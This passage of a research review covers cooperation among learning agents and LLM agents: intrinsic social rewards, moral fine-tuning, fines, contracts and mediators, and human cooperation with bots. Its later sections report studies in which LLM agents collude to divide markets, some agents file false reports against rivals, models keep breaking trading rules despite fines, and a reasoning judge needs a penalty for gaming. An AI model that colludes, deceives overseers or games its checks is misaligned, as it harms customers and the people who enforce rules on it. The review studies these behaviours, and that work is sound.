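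In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five could preserve the orchard by fining those who picked too much. However, the group lost a large part of its reward to the fines. Guilt wastes no reward, but most of the group must have it, and Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

In a further test, the intrinsic reward arrived late and its benefit disappeared. Selfish learners fail in these games partly because the harm from their actions comes long after the reward for collecting apples, and a guilt or envy term penalises greedy behaviour straight away. So some of the improvement came from better-timed feedback, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that the learners failed for lack of a concern for fairness.

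### A reward for influencing others

Inequity aversion requires each agent to know what all the others are earning, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded an agent for changing what other agents do, which doesn't require knowing what they earn.

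At each step, agent *k* considers the moves it could have made instead and works out how agent *j* would have responded to each. Averaging these responses shows how *j* would behave if it took no account of *k*. The influence reward is the distance between that average and *j*'s behaviour given *k*'s actual move, summed over the other agents:

influence of *k* = Σ KL[ *p*(*j*'s action | *k*'s action) ‖ *p*(*j*'s action) ]

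The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose *j* will head for the orchard with probability 0.9 after *k*'s actual move, but only 0.5 on average over the moves *k* might have made. The reward is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probability were 0.9 whatever *k* did, the reward would be zero.

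Groups that contained agents with this reward collected more in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups of ordinary learners. They also did better than learners that could observe everyone's actions but got no reward for influence. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple. Another agent, which could see only part of the map, learned that this movement meant apples were nearby. The influencer's movements had become a signal, which Jaques and colleagues compare to the dance bees use to direct others to food.

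The influence reward is hard to call a motive to cooperate, though, because its formula contains nothing about anyone's welfare, and an agent that blocked a doorway would also have influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the results may depend on the environment. They had a better argument for a version in which agents exchanged messages and earned the influence reward only for influencing others through them. The listeners chose their moves purely to get apples, so they had no reason to heed a message unless it helped them. In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of the agent that wrote the messages received no reward for apples.

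### Motives that evolve

Hughes and colleagues had to search for good weights on guilt and envy by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let a simulated evolution find the motive. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a reward network, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward:

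*u* = *v*₁ × max(0, *W*₁·*f* + *c*₁) + *v*₂ × max(0, *W*₂·*f* + *c*₂)

Here *f* lists the players' recent rewards, with the agent's own first, and evolution sets all the other numbers. Depending on those numbers, other agents' success may raise an agent's internal reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. The policy learned quickly, within a lifetime of play, while evolution changed the reward network slowly, by copying the more successful networks and mutating the copies.

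The motives that evolved depended on how Wang and colleagues defined success. When each agent had its own reward network, survived according to its own score and met random partners, the networks tended to become selfish. Groups of these agents did no better in Cleanup than groups without an intrinsic reward, which earned about zero, and only moderately better in Harvest. Putting the agents that had recently cooperated most into the same groups led to high scores, but only if the agents also had reward networks. This grouping also required an honest, visible record of who had cooperated.

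Wang and colleagues then had all five players in a game share one reward network. They selected this network by the group's total score, but still selected each policy network by its own player's score. Groups with random partners now did about as well as agents with the hand-made guilt and envy terms. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, but in Harvest the two weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ grew large with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues read this as a more complex motive that kept others from overusing the apples.

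Commercial agents mostly face the kind of selection that produced selfishness here. A company that replaces its negotiating agent whenever a rival product earns it more selects for the agent's own score, and nobody pays for an agent to increase the total earned by both sides. The exception is a market in which the same agents meet repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues' simulation suggested that cooperative models may earn more for their users in such a market.

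### Should every agent have the same motive?

Giving every agent strong altruism seems the obvious choice, but two altruists at a door can each insist that the other go first. McKee and colleagues found a version of this problem when they gave agents a **Social Value Orientation**, a psychological measure of how someone would like to divide rewards between themselves and others. They expressed it as an angle:

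angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

An agent that earns as much as the others average is at 45°. One that earns 20 while the others average 5 is at 14°. Each agent has a target angle and loses utility in proportion to its distance from the target:

utility = own reward − weight × |target angle − actual angle|

A target of 0° describes an individualist, 45° someone who wants equal shares, and 90° an altruist who wants the others to have everything. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the total reward per group and, in brackets, an equality score that is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent takes everything.

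| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents got most of it. Some agents had to eat the apples, so a minority did so against their own preference while most specialised in serving the group. The varied population with an average of 75° shared its rewards much more evenly and earned over three times as much in Cleanup.

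McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations do better, but their comparison supports this less firmly than it appears. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the diverse one differs from the altruists in both its average and its diversity. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, diversity made little difference, and both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the diverse populations with a high average, a wider spread of targets came with a slightly higher median reward in the Harvest variant, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. Strong but incomplete concern for others may explain more of the result than diversity does.

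The targets did affect behaviour in sensible ways. In a population whose targets averaged 75°, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple on a patch and kept further from other agents, which protected the patches. In Cleanup they removed more waste and set off for the river while there were still apples to pick. Overall, though, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

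*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the same measure to make LLM agents more like people. It gives the agents different personas, because language models tend to underrepresent how much people differ. A researcher who knows how social preferences are distributed in a population could then simulate that population instead of repeatedly simulating an average person.

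### Willing to cooperate, unable to agree how

Even an agent with a motive to cooperate may not be able to tell which action counts as cooperating. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied ten Q-learning agents that met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator lost 1 point and its partner gained 5. Each agent carried a label, 0 or 1, that its partner could see. A central authority gave label 1 to agents that cooperated with a partner labelled 1 or defected on one labelled 0, and label 0 to the rest. Models in which agents copy more successful ones predict up to 70 or 75 percent cooperation under this rule. The Q-learners mostly defected, and did little better than under a rule that gave everyone the same label. Reputation had turned the dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which mutual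 defection is still an equilibrium.

Anastassacos and colleagues then added an intrinsic reward for **introspection**. Besides its actual payoff, an agent received the payoff it would have got by playing against itself:

reward = (1 − *s*) × actual payoff + *s* × payoff against itself

In the reference game, an agent with this reward would cooperate with a cooperator once *s* reached 7/20 (0.35), and with a defector once *s* reached 17/30 (0.57). A defector playing against itself gets only 17 points, so the reward makes defection less attractive without taking the partner's welfare into account.

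In the experiment, cooperation rose with the weight on introspection up to 0.8, then fell to around 50 percent at the maximum weight, because an agent rewarded only for imagined encounters learns nothing about its real ones. However, the paper elsewhere calls 0.6 optimal, and its printed formula applies the weight to the actual payoff rather than the imagined one.

Even at the level of introspection that the paper calls optimal, cooperation didn't exceed 75 percent, although the agents used conditional strategies almost 90 percent of the time. Some had learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and defect against those labelled 0, and others the reverse. Either rule can sustain cooperation if everyone follows it. The intrinsic reward made agents more willing to cooperate but didn't favor one rule over the other.

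A few agents with a fixed rule solved the problem. When 5 percent of the population always cooperated with agents labelled 1 and with no others, and the rest had introspection at 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90 percent. Cooperation was much harder to achieve when the agents also had to learn how to assign the labels. Giving half the population fixed rules then produced only 30 percent cooperation among the learners, and adding introspection raised it to 80 percent.

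Agents may also be unsure whether they face a dilemma. Orzan and colleagues had pairs of agents play public goods games in which the multiplier varied and each agent saw it with some error. With 4 coins each and a multiplier of 3.5, even a selfish player does better by contributing, getting 14 coins instead of 11 if the other contributes and 7 instead of 4 if not. Uncertainty about the multiplier made agents contribute less even in games like this. The same self-play reward increased contributions both in these games and in true dilemmas, so an intrinsic motive can also make up for poor information about the game.

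### Moral rewards for language models

An LLM agent already has tendencies from its training text, so any new motive has to compete with them. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, by having it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for moral rewards based on two schools of ethics. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to *w* = 1 in the altruism formula. The deontological reward, based on ethics that judges acts by rules, penalizes defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round and gives zero for any other legal move.

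The rewards changed how the model played, even when earlier training had made it selfish. What it learned partly carried over to four other two-player games it had not practised. This transfer is the result that matters most to designers, because they cannot train an agent on every dilemma it will meet.

But the transfer was limited, which makes it doubtful that the model had acquired a moral motive. Training could produce an agent that always cooperated. Changing the order in which the prompt listed the payoffs affected the model's choices, and without any payoffs in the prompt it chose almost at random. A person who had learned not to betray cooperative partners wouldn't choose differently because the payoffs were listed in a different order. The model seems to have learned something closer to a habit of picking the cooperative option in a familiar kind of prompt, much like the equal-split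 habit in the climate game.

One response is to reward the model's reasons as well as, or instead of, its moves. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on Tennant and colleagues' method but drops the reward for the move. The agent's reward is its payoff from the game plus half of a 0-to-4 score that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives its reasoning. The score depends partly on whether the reasoning supports the chosen action, and there is a penalty for gaming the judge. No one has checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements, so an agent could earn high scores for reasoning that people would not judge to be moral.

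Rewarding a model's reasoning can change its answers to new questions. *MoralReason* (2025) scored how closely a model's answers to unfamiliar moral dilemmas followed the intended theory. The score rose from about 0.21 to 0.96 after utilitarian training and to 0.66 after deontological training. Virtue ethics, which judges character, was harder to teach. Answering a written dilemma is easier than playing a game in one respect, because no other player can exploit the answer.

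*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses examples instead of rewards. It calculates what an agent with a given utility function would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices. One version is purely selfish. The other follows *homo moralis*, a model from economics that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, much like the introspection reward. The designer can state exactly which motive the examples express, but the model may learn to imitate the choices without learning the reason for them.

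The risk of exploitation remains whichever method a designer uses. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit. In the reference game, an agent that had fully learned to maximise the utilitarian reward would cooperate with a constant defector, because the pair then earns 37 points a round instead of the 34 it earns if both defect. The agent itself would earn 0 instead of 17. The deontological rule penalises defecting only on a partner who has just cooperated, so it permits self-defence. But it doesn't reward self-defence, and an agent that always cooperates never incurs the penalty.

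## Can rewards, penalties and contracts secure cooperation from outside?

Even a purely selfish agent will cooperate if somebody changes what cooperation pays. A fine, a payment or a contract can do this without touching the agent's own goals. Suppose an authority charges *f* points for every defection in the reference game. Your payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
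| **You cooperate** | 30 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 37 − *f* | 17 − *f* |

If defecting carries a fine *f*, cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting once *f* reaches 7, the value of greed in the game. Cooperating with a defector is at least as good once *f* reaches 17, the value of fear. A fine between 7 and 17 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which it makes sense to cooperate only if the chance that your partner will is at least (17 − *f*)/10. At a fine of 12, that is 50 percent. Above 17, cooperating is better whatever your partner does.

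If the authority catches only half of all defections, it has to double the fine, so the thresholds become 14 and 34. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the chance of detection times the size of the sanction must at least equal the gain from misbehaving.

If a fine stops everyone from defecting, nobody pays it. Paying players to cooperate has the same thresholds as fining defectors but costs more. A subsidy of 17 points each comes to 34 a round, while the two players gain only 26 by cooperating. A planner could recover the money by taxing each player 17 points whatever they do, but then cooperators would get their tax back and defectors would lose 17 points, as they would under the fine.

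### Who does the punishing?

Flatmates have no outside authority to fine the one who never cleans, so they have to punish each other. Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone gets a cleaner kitchen but only the person who confronts the free-rider bears the unpleasantness. A selfish flatmate would leave the confrontation to someone else, so punishing creates the same dilemma as cleaning.

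*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) found that players in a public goods game often paid to punish free-riders even when they had nothing to gain by it, and that this punishment kept cooperation going.

Language models seem more reluctant. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment in which players choose each round between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Seven agents played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. Members of the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens and could spend one to take three tokens from another member or give them one.

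Agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as the people in the original experiment (18.3). But the ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 for the people and 0.06 for Llama, and all the models rewarded more than they punished. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed only 5.4 tokens and joined the sanctioning group 28 percent of the time. The models tested are old. Llama's agents show that a group can cooperate with hardly any punishment if its members are already inclined to contribute.

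Where that inclination is missing, the size of the punishment matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed strategies the researchers assigned and copied more successful ones. Defectors took over when the language model chose the penalties. When the researchers set the penalty at 3 and the punisher's own loss at 1, all the agents ended up with a strategy of cooperating and punishing.

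### Agents that learn to pay one another

An agent could reward a free-rider for cooperating instead of punishing it. The simplest method, called gifting, adds "give a reward" to the moves an agent can choose. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning makes poor use of gifting. The giver loses reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, often in a later game, when nothing connects the benefit to the gift.

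Their solution was to give each agent a separate incentive function, a small neural network that decides how much to pay each of the others for what they have just done. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game. Each receives its own reward from the environment plus whatever the others pay it.
2. Each agent adjusts its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
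4. Each agent works out how its payments changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own reward in the second game. It then adjusts its incentive function to increase

own reward in the second game − *c* × payments made in the first,

where *c* sets how much the agent minds paying.

The fourth step multiplies the effect of a slightly larger payment on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy change on the payer's reward. An agent therefore learns to pay only for behaviour that benefits itself.

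Yang and colleagues tested this in a game where one agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or all went for the door. Agents that could give gifts solved the game in some runs but not others. Those with incentive functions came close to the best possible total of 9, because the agent at the door learned to reward the one at the lever. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected more than agents with the guilt and envy terms that Hughes and colleagues had designed.

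Yang and colleagues also proved that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But when they paired one with an ordinary learner, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. This is tempting because both players do slightly better than they would if both defected. In the reference game, a defector that gives its partner 18 points for cooperating keeps 19, whereas mutual defection would leave each with 17. Together, though, they earn 37 points instead of the 60 they would get from mutual cooperation. The agents in these experiments had no way of refusing the rewards.

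### Binding contracts

Two players of the reference game could sign a binding contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays the victim *t* points. A lone defector then gets 37 − *t* and a lone cooperator gets *t*. Cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator if *t* is at least 7, and to a defector if *t* is at least 17. These thresholds are the same as with the fine, but the points stay between the players. The contract takes effect only once both have signed. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that payments each player can promise alone will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

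They also tested contracts with the six models that had mostly defected in single rounds. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning proposal took effect if everyone accepted it. Average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.80 on the scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation, compared with 0.59 for repeated play. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

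Contracts did not benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent can evidently accept a contract that secures cooperation but is a bad deal for the agent itself.

An alternative is a **mediator**, a third party that makes the move for any player who delegates to it. In the reference game, it could promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. A player who delegates then never does worse than by defecting. Mediators brought the average to 0.70. They did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate.

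In these games a contract only has to name a move. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with more to negotiate. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares and must give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but can break the promise. Without contracts, the agents broke 32 percent of these promises on average, from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

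Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate, before the game, which squares each would pay for. In one version, a separate language model acting as judge summarised the agreement in a form a program could read, and the program transferred the chips automatically. The pairs' joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one agent needed help, nearly all the benefit went to that agent, whose average score rose by 68 percent.

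In the other version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge decided at each step whether it applied. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 46 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent under coded contracts and 61 percent with no contract. The agreements covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually not quite enough to finish. The agents also made fewer extra trades, often explaining that the contract already gave them what they needed.

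### Fines for language-model agents

A language model has no bank account, so it isn't obvious what fining it means. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests subtracting points from the reward of agents that are still learning. For LLM agents, it suggests rejecting their outputs, lowering their trust scores or restricting what they may do. In most experiments, the fine reduces a profit that the prompt tells the agent to maximise.

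Some of the best evidence that outside penalties work comes from markets, where the penalised behaviour is a kind of cooperation. Two firms that keep prices high together solve their own dilemma at their customers' expense. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of LLM agents decide how much of two products to make. Without intervention, such agents tend to divide the market, with each dominating one product. In one condition, the prompt forbade this. In another, a monitoring program checked public market data for signs of market division and applied a published series of penalties: a warning, then a fine, then suspension, with a way to regain good standing.

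Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the ungoverned runs and 5.6 percent of the runs with penalties. The written ban alone made no reliable difference. The agents' behaviour depended on whether the rule had consequences, as one would expect of agents told to maximise profit.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a much weaker result. A language model acting as a "warden" set the fines in a game where firms choose prices. The fines generally had little effect on collusion and made the market less efficient. They amounted to a few percent of profit, so they may have been smaller than the gain from colluding. The two experiments also used different games, and a warden's judgement is harder to predict than a published schedule.

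A penalty also works only if the agent can act on it. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, agents were fined for trading without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were never fined. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650. Both models kept breaking the rules despite fines of about $2,280 per violation. Raising the fine would deter a model that had decided the violations were worth the money, but it might not deter one that couldn't keep track of the rules.

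### When incentives crowd out goodwill

Among people, a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine for twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly, and it didn't fall again when the fine ended.

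Economists call this **crowding out**. The usual explanation is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy, which displaced their social reasons for being on time (summarised by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019, who revisited the study).

In the reference game, this could happen to a player who values a partner's points at 0.3 of their own. If this player defects on a cooperator, they gain 7 points but the partner loses 30, which the player counts as a loss of 9, so the player cooperates. A fine of 5 for defecting gives the player one more reason to cooperate, as long as they still care about the partner. But if the player comes to see the fine as a fee for defecting and stops caring, defecting earns 32 points after the fine and cooperating earns 30, so the player defects. A fine of 8 would have secured cooperation even from a player who didn't care. Crowding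 out therefore does the most damage when the fine is too small to work by itself, and if the concern doesn't return, the player will still defect after the fine is removed.

People can also take a threat as a sign of distrust. In a trust game run by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, the first player could threaten to fine the second for returning too little. Second players returned less when the first player made this threat than when no fine was available, and returned the most when the first player could have made it but chose not to.

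Some fines work as intended. When a French city began to charge parents for collecting their children late, lateness fell. The city had consulted parents beforehand and justified the charge by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The scheme differed from the Israeli study in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference mattered. But presenting the fine as a response to harm makes it harder to mistake for a price.

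A reinforcement learner with a built-in guilt term subtracts both the guilt and any fine from its points. Designers usually fix the weight on guilt, so the fine cannot reduce it. Crowding out could still happen where the motive itself evolves, as in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. If fines made every agent cooperate, agents without a social motive would do as well as those with one, and selection would no longer preserve the motive.

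It is unclear whether incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation in LLM agents. The agents learned from text by people who know the difference between a price and a punishment, so a fine in the prompt might make them treat the game as purely commercial. Agents traded less under ordinary-language contracts, and their explanations suggest that they overestimated what the contract covered, not that they lost goodwill. The drop does resemble crowding out, since a formal agreement replaced voluntary help. Neither Wyse and colleagues nor Tewolde and colleagues removed the incentive to see whether cooperation ended up below its original level, which was the crucial step of the day-care study.

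### Incentives compared with built-in motives

A fine deters only while someone might impose it, whereas a built-in motive to cooperate persists after monitoring ends. But even a temporary fine can have a lasting effect in a stag hunt, because once both players cooperate, neither gains by stopping first.

Partners can exploit an agent that is built to be kind, whereas under external enforcement they can exploit the enforcer. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules, and at first removed every agent that was reported. Half the agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave in other areas too. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, these agents filed false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained them to. Honest agents were removed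 nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In a fishing game, the same agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because removing those who overfished left more fish for the agents that reported them.

Checking the reports helped, and so did keeping track of who filed them. Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable scheme gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*))

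Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that a checker confirmed, *n* the number it rejected, and *k* the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. With *k* = 3, one false report reduces this to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. After two false reports it needs eighteen. Reports from unreliable agents count for less and eventually stop triggering checks. This scheme came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. A harsher rule, which removed any agent that filed a rejected report, sometimes did better, but in one case it did worse than chance because it also removed honest agents that had made mistakes.

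An authority setting a fine needs to know roughly what the agent gains by defecting, what share of defections it will catch, and whether the agent responds to losses. It doesn't need to know how the agent makes decisions, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explicitly treat their agents as black boxes. Installing a motive, by contrast, requires control over the agent's training or instructions, which its partners rarely have. Like fines, the learned payments of Yang and colleagues work from outside, but they are unusually demanding because the payer must observe or estimate what the other agent sees, does and earns, and model how it learns.

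For an outsider, the biggest difference is that penalties are easier to check than motives. The furniture buyer can read a clause that charges the supplier for each day a delivery is late, and can ask whether the supplier has ever paid such a charge. The buyer can't see Sam's motive and would have to infer it from Sam's behaviour, but a delivery can be punctual because of kindness, habit or fear of the penalty.

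A visible rule doesn't explain an agent's behaviour either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found that when LLM agents were trained in simulated markets, the same prices could come from an agent that punishes rivals or from one that is merely deterred. The researchers told them apart by copying the game, forcing one agent to deviate in the copy, and comparing how the others responded. A regulator with access to the agents could run the same kind of test. The buyer has only Sam's emails and the contract, but can at least make sure that a late delivery would cost the supplier more than it gains.

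## Do people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine?

A contract can protect the furniture buyer from a late delivery, but the supplier also depends on how the buyer treats Sam. If the buyer learns that Sam is an AI, it might hide more of its own slack or keep its promises less carefully. To test whether this happens, researchers have to vary what people believe about their partner separately from what the partner is. Machines and humans play differently, so someone who defects on a bot may be reacting to its moves rather than to the belief that it is a machine.

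### An experiment with false labels

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) told half of their participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot, and deceived the other half. In December 2017 and January 2018 they recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner.

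| | Label: "human" | Label: "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 people | 188 people |

The bot ran S++, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs only a few rounds to learn to play effectively, whereas the Q-learning agents described earlier trained for millions. S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

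Ignoring the labels, people cooperated 46 percent of the time with the bot and 41 percent with other people. The bot did better mainly because cooperation with it stayed steady, while cooperation between people declined during the game. But participants who knew they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less than those who thought it was a person, which more than cancelled this advantage. In the reference game, a drop of that size would lower the score of a bot that always cooperates by 3 points a round.

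Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that labelling a partner as a bot had no significant effect on cooperation in the first round, before anyone had seen the partner move. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether it had cooperated or defected so far. In the researchers' statistical model of the second round, a partner's earlier cooperation had about twice as much influence as the label.

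Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the gap as a prior bias against bots. Such a bias would probably have appeared in the first round, which showed no clear gap, but the first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. If about half of the players cooperate, the estimate corresponds to a gap of 3 percentage points, give or take 7, so the true gap could have been zero or ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people were biased from the start or became less cooperative during the game.

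The researchers also detected no change in the label's effect over the 50 rounds, even though participants had many chances to see that the bot returned cooperation. A known bot eventually got about as much cooperation as a known human, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

The bot adapted to the people it was playing. S++ keeps its strategy as long as its payoffs meet a threshold called its **aspiration level**, and otherwise it explores others. The level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and as it falls, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. It fell in games with people, and fell further when they knew they were playing a bot. In simulated games between bots, it stayed much higher. Some of the gap in later rounds may therefore have come from the bot trying less often for mutual cooperation with people who knew it was a bot.

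Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested whether advice would increase cooperation. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot, but added that, according to the data, people do better when they treat the bot like a human. These participants cooperated about as often as those who hadn't received the advice. The advice was plausible, since players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). But a single sentence is a weak treatment, and it included no details of how the bot played.

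### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

A bot has no use for its winnings, so people may feel that defecting against it hurts nobody. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) removed this reason to defect in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* by having ChatGPT decide on behalf of real participants, who received the payoffs. Of the 3,552 people in their online experiment, 2,905 played the games, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

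In some groups, a random draw determined whether ChatGPT decided for a participant. In others, the participant chose whether to delegate to ChatGPT. In most groups, the other player made two decisions, one in case they faced the person and one in case they faced ChatGPT.

Three of the five games were social dilemmas as defined here: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a trust game. The fourth was a coordination game, in which both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. The fifth was the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 10 units of money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

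| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: average returned, out of 6 units | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Coordination game: picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

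All seven differences were statistically significant, though the last was tiny. People treated ChatGPT worse both when fear was the only reason not to cooperate, as in the stag hunt, and when greed was the only reason, as for the second player in the trust game. In the coordination game nobody gains from a mismatch, so the fall there suggests that people found ChatGPT's choice harder to guess.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), Dvorak and colleagues estimated how these differences would affect earnings by matching participants' decisions with one another and calculating the payoffs. When both players acted as they would towards ChatGPT, they earned 6 percent less on average than when both acted as they would towards a person. The loss ranged from 3 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 percent in the ultimatum game.

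ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma, but the participants couldn't discover this because they received no feedback between games. Adjusting ChatGPT to the person it represented, using that person's answers to seven personality questions, didn't help. Nearly half the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this didn't significantly reduce the effect.

In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, some groups didn't know whether the other person had handed the decision to ChatGPT. The researchers combined all seven decisions into an index that rises as people make choices better for the players' payoffs. The index averaged 0.71 when people knew their partner hadn't used ChatGPT, 0.63 when they knew their partner had, and 0.71 when they didn't know.

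They expected others to delegate, so a belief that delegation was rare doesn't explain this. Participants in these groups delegated 41 percent of their decisions. If people had weighted the two cases by that rate, the index would have been about 0.68. The possibility of facing a machine evidently didn't have the same effect as the certainty of facing one, which complicates the case for making machines identify themselves.

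The design of Dvorak and colleagues' study may have exaggerated how differently participants treat people and ChatGPT. Someone who enters one decision for a human and another for an AI may assume the researchers expect the answers to differ. But in the false-label experiment, each participant saw only one label, and the gap in cooperation was at least as large as in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. So the side-by-side questions probably don't explain the whole effect.

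### How large is the penalty across studies?

Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who had both worked on the false-label experiment, called the gap a "machine penalty" in a 2024 review with Azim Shariff. Anwar and Georgalos think it is clearest in single-round games without communication.

Other reviews report more mixed findings. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Chugunova and Sele's (2022) review of 138 papers found that people respond less emotionally to machines, try less to imagine what they are thinking, and cooperate less with them. Yasseri and colleagues cite the same review, along with Christoph March's 2021 review of experiments with computer players, as evidence that AI does not consistently reduce or increase cooperation.

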